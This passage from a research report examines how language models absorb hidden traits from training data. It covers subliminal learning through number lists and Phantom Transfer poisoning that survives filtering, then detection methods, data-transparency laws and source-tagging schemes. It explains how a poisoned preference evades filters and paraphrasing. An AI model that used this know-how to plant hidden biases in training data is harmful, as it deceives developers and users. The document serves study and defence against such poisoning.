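The gradient is the same for both parameters, so training raises them equally until each is 0.5. The student now gives the teacher's answer and has half the teacher's fondness for owls, although its training data contained only the number 1. In a different model, where fondness for owls is *a* − *b*, the student would learn the same answer but its fondness would stay at 0.

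The argument also works for a model with many parameters. Let Δ be the small difference between the teacher's parameters and the student's, and let J describe how the student's outputs respond to small changes in its parameters. With a squared loss like the one above, a training step of size η moves the student by about ηJᵀJΔ. Multiplying this step by Δ, entry by entry, and adding up the products gives:

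Δ · step ≈ η |JΔ|²

A square can't be negative, so the first step never takes the student away from the teacher, whatever the training text is about.

This guarantee covers only one small step of training. Kitkana and Arora tested longer training on models that classify handwritten digits, in a study published by BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety. The two gradients pointed slightly in the same direction throughout training. When they removed the part of each step that pointed towards the trait, the student still learned to imitate the teacher but picked up much less of the trait.

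### From an instruction to a direction

The gradient argument doesn't quite fit the owl teacher, because its preference came from an instruction, not from a change in its parameters. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation that fits in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. They recorded a model's activity with an instruction such as "You love cats" and with a neutral one, then averaged the difference. Adding this average, called a steering vector, to the activity of an uninstructed model had much the same effect as the instruction.

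They then removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote its numbers, leaving the instruction in place. Students trained on these numbers acquired almost none of the preference. Fine-tuning on the unaltered numbers gave the student a similar vector, and undoing that change removed over half of the new behaviour.

On this account, the vector makes the teacher talk more about cats and has side effects on which digits it writes. Only the side effects appear in the numbers. A student with the same internals can reproduce them by learning the vector, which makes it talk more about cats too. Another model represents cats differently, so training on the same digits doesn't have that effect. In a test with 16 animals, the preferences that transferred were mostly those that a vector could produce by itself. A vector could not produce a preference for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs, and students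 did not learn to prefer them.

The effect is also fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, studied LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. In their open models, a preference transferred most strongly with a moderate number of added parameters and disappeared when they trained the whole model. The transfer also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. One student named wolves in 50% of its answers when the test used the same system prompt as training, but in only 13% without one. The rate before training was 9%. OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so it is unclear whether the GPT-4.1 results have the same limits.

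In *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues found that subliminal learning depends mainly on the 5% to 18% of tokens where teachers with different preferences would have written different things. Rewording the prompts or mixing data from several teachers mostly suppressed it.

The best evidence that a reader may see no sign in the data of what a model will learn from it comes from an experiment without a teacher model. Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, used a program to generate lists of random numbers and calculated how training on each number would affect a model's favourite animal. They then trained the original model on the same lists but ignored the loss on selected numbers, such as those that pushed the model away from elephants. This changed the animal that the model named. The numbers useful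 for changing its answer differed between models, and even between training runs that differed only in their random seed.

In these preliminary results, the preference came from the choice of which numbers to ignore. The numbers themselves certainly had no hidden meaning, because nobody with a preference wrote them. A person who read the lists with the ignored numbers crossed out would learn nothing about elephants.

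### Phantom Transfer

Developers rarely train chatbots on lists of numbers, but they often train them on answers from other models. Draganov and colleagues therefore had a teacher model write short answers to ordinary requests while favouring Catholicism, Joseph Stalin, Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom. They removed every answer that mentioned the favoured subject or that a language model rated as even slightly positive about it. The remaining answers look harmless. For example, the pro-British teacher wrote "A software intermediary" when asked to explain what an API is.

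Students trained on these answers still acquired the preference, even when the students came from a different developer than the teacher. Draganov and colleagues then tried filtering the data further. One filter was a language model that was told the target and exactly how the researchers had made the data. None of their main filters flagged more than 6% of the answers, and they flagged about as many in clean data. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 Mini named the target when asked for its favourite leader, religion or the like. Students trained on clean data almost never named it.

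| Target | A random tenth of the data removed | Filtered by the informed model | Every answer paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 66% | 46% | 32% |
| Reagan | 78% | 68% | 24% |
| Stalin | 59% | 55% | 22% |
| United Kingdom | 36% | 32% | 52% |

Draganov and colleagues call even the largest reductions marginal. That seems too pessimistic about paraphrasing, which more than halved the effect for three of the four targets, although it reduced it less in the larger GPT-4.1. The increase for the United Kingdom suggests that single results are noisy.

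One of the answers that the informed filter caught was a list of things people forget to buy for a party, which included "bin liners", the British term for trash bags. An earlier version of the pro-Stalin data was full of phrases about forging ahead. *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* reports tests that seem to rule out critics' suspicion that such leftover hints caused the whole effect.

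### Finding the trait in the whole dataset

Jürß and Liò looked for the trait in the dataset as a whole. They used a standard program that turns a text into an embedding, a list of numbers representing its meaning, and calculated:

signature = average of (embedding of the suspect answer − embedding of a clean answer to the same request)

Averaging reduces noise here, as it did for Matlin and colleagues' influence scores, so it can reveal a bias too weak to notice in any one answer. If the bias shifts each answer by a twentieth of the normal variation between answers, nobody will spot it by reading a few. But in the average of 10,000 independent answers, the shift is five times the remaining variation.

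They then listed the 20 terms from a large vocabulary that were closest to the signature. When the clean answers came from the same model as the suspect ones, the list contained a term related to the true topic for 97% of the datasets, and a term related to any given wrong topic only 7% of the time. When they had to use clean answers from other models, the figures were 57% and 11%. For GPT-4.1's pro-British data, the list from one version of the method included "telly", "bloke" and "chap".

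The method often identifies only the general area, and it sometimes confused Reagan with Stalin. It also can't distinguish praise from criticism. Jürß and Liò tested it only on datasets in which a single bias affected all the answers. Such a bias is much easier to find than a few biased answers in a mixed collection.

Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, in *GhostBusters* (November 2026), use the student model to find the trait with GradDiff, a method that needs no list of candidate traits. According to Barlark's *Researchers Find the Ghost, Admit It Only Haunts the Lab* (2026), an AI-written satirical summary of the study, they had 4,000 poisoned answers per target, each paired with a clean answer. Judging by its name and its output, GradDiff compares the gradients for the two sets of answers and describes the difference with labelled features. What the paired answers share should largely cancel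 out, leaving what the poisoned one adds.

GradDiff's labels were British spelling, devotional language, US politics and Soviet history, which were in the right area for all four targets. A method called ActDiff, presumably based on the model's activity, gave labels less clearly related to the targets.

The researchers also tried to remove a known preference by replacing 1% of the poisoned answers with their clean counterparts:

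| How they chose the answers to replace | How often the student then named the target |
|---|---|
| No replacement | 63% |
| At random | 61% |
| Language-model judge | 54% |
| MAGIC | 37% |
| SwapMagic, their own method | 31% |

MAGIC, Ilyas and Engstrom's exact influence calculation, found answers that mattered far more than those the judge chose. So a reader might work out a dataset's topic and still be poor at picking out the answers that teach it.

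Barlark also relays the study's caveats that its methods were slow and expensive, that Phantom Transfer is an unusually favourable test for them, and that early attempts in more realistic settings failed. A developer who suspects a dataset also won't usually have a clean counterpart for every answer.

### Invisible or just faint?

Two of Google DeepMind's seven hypotheses about why filtering fails concern the examples that remain. These may show the trait too mildly for a filter to detect, or they may be unrelated to it, as in subliminal learning.

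The second explanation fits best for lists of numbers, because the signal depends on the particular model and Long and Paulo produced a similar effect with numbers that had no author. Ordinary language can apparently carry such a signal too. Jürß and Liò cite a study by Gisler, He and Qiu in which a preference passed to a student model through faithful paraphrases, and even through text that argued against that preference.

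Phantom Transfer seems more likely to work through faint traces of meaning in the text. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* points out that a preference can pass between different models if the teacher answers open-ended questions instead of writing numbers. Models from different developers share few internal quirks, but they have all learned that "bloke" is British. Draganov and colleagues also found a stronger effect with open-ended requests, which give the teacher more freedom in its wording. They trained a classifier to sort single answers into clean data and the four kinds of poisoned data. It was right about 30% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, so even single answers contain a little information about the target.

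Draganov and colleagues also used a steering vector to make a teacher favour a target, and left its openly biased answers in the data. These answers transferred the preference less well than the filtered ones had. This result fits poorly with the reading that faint hints of a topic are enough, because obvious hints should presumably work better.

The faint meanings may also be real but unimportant. A teacher that loves Britain may write "bloke" more often while something else in its answers changes the student. To test this, researchers could start with a poisoned dataset and a clean answer to each request. They would replace poisoned answers with the clean ones until the average difference in meaning disappeared, then train students from the teacher's own family and from others. For comparison, they would replace the same number of answers at random.

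If the preference disappeared in all the students but remained after the random replacements, the students had probably learned it from faint meaning in the data. If it disappeared only in students from other model families, students from the teacher's own family were also learning from a signal specific to that family. If it remained in all the students, the embeddings had missed whatever the students learned it from.

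Researchers could use the same datasets to test whether people can detect what the filters missed. Draganov and colleagues thought their poisoned answers looked harmless, but they did not formally test human readers. Experts in British English or Catholic writing could compare large batches of poisoned and clean answers, without knowing which were which, and try to name the topic. They would need large batches because a single phrase such as "bin liners" is not enough evidence.

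## Who is able to check, and what training could record

Experts can search a dataset for hidden preferences only if its developer lets them see it, and most developers don't. Many tracing experiments use Olmo models because Ai2 publishes their data, training recipe and checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training). Outsiders can't run the same experiments on ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini.

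### What each method requires

| Method | Finished parameters | Training data | Checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching the corpus | No | Yes | No |
| Features and circuits | Yes | No | No |
| Influence functions | Yes | Yes | No |
| Following the whole training run | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Probes that compare a model before and after a training stage | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Repeating one training stage without some of its data | Yes | Yes | Yes |

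People who use a commercial chatbot have none of these and can only study its answers. If a developer releases the parameters, as Meta and DeepSeek do, outsiders can look for features and circuits. Everything else in the table requires the training data, which even developers who call their models open rarely release. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases, and none came with the data recipe that the standard definition of open source requires. Most exceptions come from non-profits and public bodies, such as Ai2 and a Swiss public consortium that has released the parameters, data and training code of a national model.

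### What companies publish about their data

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they had made public. Twelve of the questions cover how a company acquired its training data. Five more cover the data itself, including its size, its languages and whether any third party has access to it.

| Company | Acquiring the data | The data itself |
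|---|---|---|
| IBM | 100% | 100% |
| AI21 Labs | 92% | 0% |
| Writer | 58% | 40% |
| Meta | 33% | 20% |
| Google | 33% | 0% |
| Anthropic | 25% | 0% |
| OpenAI | 8% | 0% |
| xAI | 0% | 0% |
| Average of all 13 | 31% | 15% |

The scores are for models that were current in May 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude 4. The average score across all 100 questions fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41. But 55 of the questions were new and some of the others were stricter, so companies may not have become that much more secretive.

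No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported, which outsiders need to know to tell skill from memorization. Even a good score on sources wouldn't mean a company had disclosed enough for tracing, because the index covers only the five largest sources of each kind and has no questions about checkpoints. A list of the largest sources would not have revealed the accidental translations in PaLM's corpus.

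### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content, using the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The duty has applied to newly released models, including open ones, since 2 August 2025, and developers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

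The form covers every stage of training, but the level of detail depends on the kind of data:

| Kind of data | What the developer must state | What it may leave out |
|---|---|---|
| All text | One of three size ranges | The mix of sources |
| Public datasets | The name of each one that exceeds 3% of the public data of its type, such as text or images | The names of smaller ones |
| Web pages it collected itself | The top 10% of domain names by amount of content | Other domains and all individual pages |
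| Data licensed from rightsholders | Whether there is any, and of what type | Who supplied it and what it contains |
| Data from its users | Whether it used any, and from which services | The data itself |
| Output of other AI models | The names of those models, if they are on the market | The output itself |

The middle size range for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. C4 and the Olmo 3 corpus would therefore both fall into it, although the Olmo 3 corpus is almost 40 times as large as C4.

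The 3% threshold is a bigger problem for tracing, because a small dataset can have a large effect. Olmo 3's mid-training used less than 2% as many tokens as its pretraining, but greatly improved its mathematics. A public dataset of that size would need only a general description. The preference pairs that made Olmo 3 less willing to refuse harmful requests were a far smaller part of the data.

The entry for AI-written text can help an investigator trace subliminal learning, which usually requires a teacher and a student that started from the same model. Knowing which models wrote the training data gives the investigator some idea of where to look.

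The summary is partly meant to help researchers assess a model's limitations, but the Commission left out the exact mix of data and how companies select it to protect trade secrets. The AI Office checks whether a developer has completed the form properly, not whether it used a particular work. The Office can find out more than the public because it can demand documents and access to models, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains. The Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

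Many summaries are missing or vague. *GPAI Training Transparency*, AIAL's tracker, lists 80 summaries and grades them from A+ to F. It also lists 46 models that seem to need a summary but for which the researchers found none. The highest grades went to small developers of open models, such as Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative. No graded summary from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta got more than a C+ for transparency or usefulness. The researchers also found no summary for several of IBM's recent models, even though IBM had the best score in the transparency index.

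California's Training Data Transparency Act, in effect since 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data in twelve categories. These include the types of data, how the developer acquired and cleaned it, and whether it includes copyrighted, private or synthetic material. *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) describes OpenAI's filing, which lists public internet sources, licensed datasets, synthetic data, and human-labelled and user data, a description that would fit almost any chatbot. *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that Anthropic's first filing was similarly general.

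According to *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026), laws like these came about partly because academics had called for "nutrition facts" for AI. Such summaries are of little use for tracing, just as a diner who falls ill can't tell from a nutrition label which ingredient was to blame. A researcher would need the texts themselves, the order in which the model processed them, and either the checkpoints or enough detail about the training to repeat it.

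Orr argues that even a detailed list of contents would be inadequate, because it would not explain why a company chose the data. ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins supports this argument, because no list of documents would have revealed the reward that seems to have started it.

### Reasons for secrecy

Developers have a strong legal reason to reveal little about their training data. Several are defending copyright lawsuits, and Anthropic settled one for $1.5 billion. The Law Society of Ireland's *AI models must now set out training-data provenance* warns that a summary published for European regulators could expose a company to claims in the United States, where courts are still deciding whether training on copyrighted work is fair use. It adds that this risk might discourage some developers from launching models in Europe.

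Companies also regard their choice of data as a trade secret. xAI argued in court that California's law violates the US Constitution by taking its trade secrets and forcing it to speak. A federal court denied the challenge in March 2026, and xAI is appealing.

Open Future (2024), a European think tank, replies that trade secrecy can't be a blanket excuse when others have legitimate reasons to know what a model learned from. It also calls open data a prerequisite for better interpretability research. That seems too strong, since Anthropic traced circuits in Claude without publishing any of Claude's data. But outsiders do need open data to connect a circuit to the texts that formed it.

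Wan and colleagues accept that lawsuits and competition encourage secrecy, but point out that these pressures can't explain why IBM answered every question about its data while Midjourney and Mistral answered none. They conclude that companies can choose whether to disclose. IBM's example shows that disclosure is possible, though IBM may have less to lose from it than other companies do. IBM sells mainly to businesses, and by its own estimate its 8-billion-parameter Granite 3 model cost only about $10 million to develop.

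A company could allow some checking without publishing its corpus. It could let independent researchers choose the behaviours to trace, run the calculations on its own computers, and then retrain a smaller model without the data those calculations identified. Outsiders would still have to trust that the company had used the complete data, unless an auditor had access to it.

### Whether small models can stand in for large ones

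Because the largest models are closed, most of the evidence about tracing comes from models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (Khaddaj, Engstrom and Madry, 2025) tested whether changing the training data affects small and large language models in the same way. The effects were generally similar, and the predictions of small models correlated highly with those of larger ones across different choices of training data. The paper also examined how the small model's size affects its usefulness for data attribution and for choosing datasets.

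This is encouraging for anyone who uses a small model to find useful or harmful data. It also fits the experiments on induction heads, in which the smallest model was a better guide than the largest model to what would help the largest model.

However, a high correlation doesn't mean that the effects are the same size. Suppose that removing each of three datasets in turn raises a model's loss by these amounts:

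| Dataset removed | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.060 | 0.006 |
| B | 0.040 | 0.004 |
| C | 0.020 | 0.002 |

The correlation is perfect, but the large model hardly depends on any of the three. Similarly, the accidental translations mattered much more for the smaller model.

The same data may also be useful overall to small and large models, even when different texts influence a particular answer. For instance, the texts that most influenced the assistant's reply about being shut down differed between small and large models. Researchers also can't use a small model to trace the source of an ability it doesn't have.

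Khaddaj, Engstrom and Madry's models were also far smaller than today's commercial ones. Findings about kinds of data probably carry over to larger models better than lists of influential documents or estimates of how much each one mattered. For example, Goodfire found that preference training made models of several sizes refuse less. A company could test this by using its small models to predict how removing a dataset would change a larger one, publishing the prediction, and then training the larger model without that dataset.

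### Keeping better records

Some useful records are easy to keep. The preference data for Olmo 2 includes the name of the model that wrote each answer, so Xiao and Aranguri could test the effect of removing particular models' answers. If a developer also logs the data order and random seed and saves regular checkpoints, its researchers can later repeat part of the run without a suspect dataset. These records make experiments possible but don't identify a source by themselves.

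Mo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DEBUGLM*, propose that the model itself should learn to name its sources. Before training, developers give each dataset a tag. The model then learns from two versions of every example. One is the ordinary question and answer. In the other, a special marker comes before the question and the dataset's tag comes after the answer. Training lowers a combined loss:

total loss = loss on the ordinary version + β × loss on the version with the marker and tag

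The constant β sets the weight of the tagged version. Ordinary users never see the tags, but a developer who adds the marker to a question gets the answer followed by the name of a dataset.

Mo and colleagues tested this on two existing models with 8 billion parameters each. They fine-tuned each model on four datasets, which covered invented authors, medical advice, common misconceptions and harmful requests. Then they used reinforcement learning on a fifth, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. The table shows how often each method identified the correct dataset for new questions, averaged over the five datasets.

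| Method | Llama-3-8B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 58% | 57% |
| Words shared in the same order | 94% | 94% |
| Similarity of meaning | 91% | 92% |
| DebugLM | 96% | 96% |
| Separate classifier with 1 billion parameters | 98% | 99% |

DebugLM did well, but the test was easy because the datasets are about very different subjects. Comparing words alone identified the right dataset 94% of the time, and the separate classifier did even better without access to the main model's internals. So a model can give the right tag by recognising the kind of question, whether or not that dataset taught it the answer.

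In another test, Mo and colleagues asked questions that required information from two tagged sources and let the model answer ten times. They counted a success if both correct tags appeared at least once, which was lenient because wrong tags didn't count against the model. DebugLM succeeded over 99% of the time, but only 30% of the Llama model's answers and 21% of the Qwen model's were correct. Here too, the models could apparently name the sources of the necessary information without being able to use it.

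In harder tests, DebugLM gave the right tag for every reworded question about the invented authors, and it beat the other methods when each of 199 authors had a separate tag. This is better evidence that the model had connected the tags with particular knowledge. But the researchers never retrained a model without one of the datasets to check whether the behaviour tagged with that dataset disappeared. Such self-reports should be treated with caution, because Claude's description of how it adds numbers was inaccurate.

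Developers can also put a dataset's tag in front of a question to make the model refuse anything related to that dataset. In the tests, this blocked almost all the intended questions and hardly any others. The model learns to refuse from additional training examples, and the knowledge remains in its parameters.

Training on two versions of every example roughly doubles the computation for that stage, and blocking requires a third version. The tagged Llama model also scored lower on the hazardous-knowledge questions than one trained without tags, 68% compared with 75%, though both tagged models did better on average. Developers can't add the tags to a model after its training is finished, and someone could fine-tune a model to give false tags.

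Mo and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows whether the method would work with millions of overlapping sources. They did not try it in pretraining, where a model learns much of what it knows. A single tag for all web pages would be useless there, so someone would have to decide how to divide the web into meaningful sources.

Another approach is to change the model's architecture. Guide Labs claims that its Steerling-8B model passes everything it generates through concepts that people can understand, so developers can see which concepts produced an answer and suppress them. The company's *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) reports that controlling the concepts reduced the share of harmful prompts that succeeded from 80% to 29%. Guide Labs calls this an initial evaluation and says it has only begun to test the method's reliability.

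Guide Labs also claims to trace answers to the documents that shaped them, but its method searches 11 billion training passages for those closest in meaning. One of the results it published for the statement that Barack Obama was the 44th US president is a page about Abraham Lincoln. Because the method searches by similarity, its results, like OLMoTrace's matches, don't show what caused an answer. Guide Labs has shown that changing Steerling's concepts changes the model's answers, but it reports no test in which it removed the retrieved documents and trained the model again. The ensembles that Dai and Gifford built for images can remove a source exactly, but they require many separately trained models.
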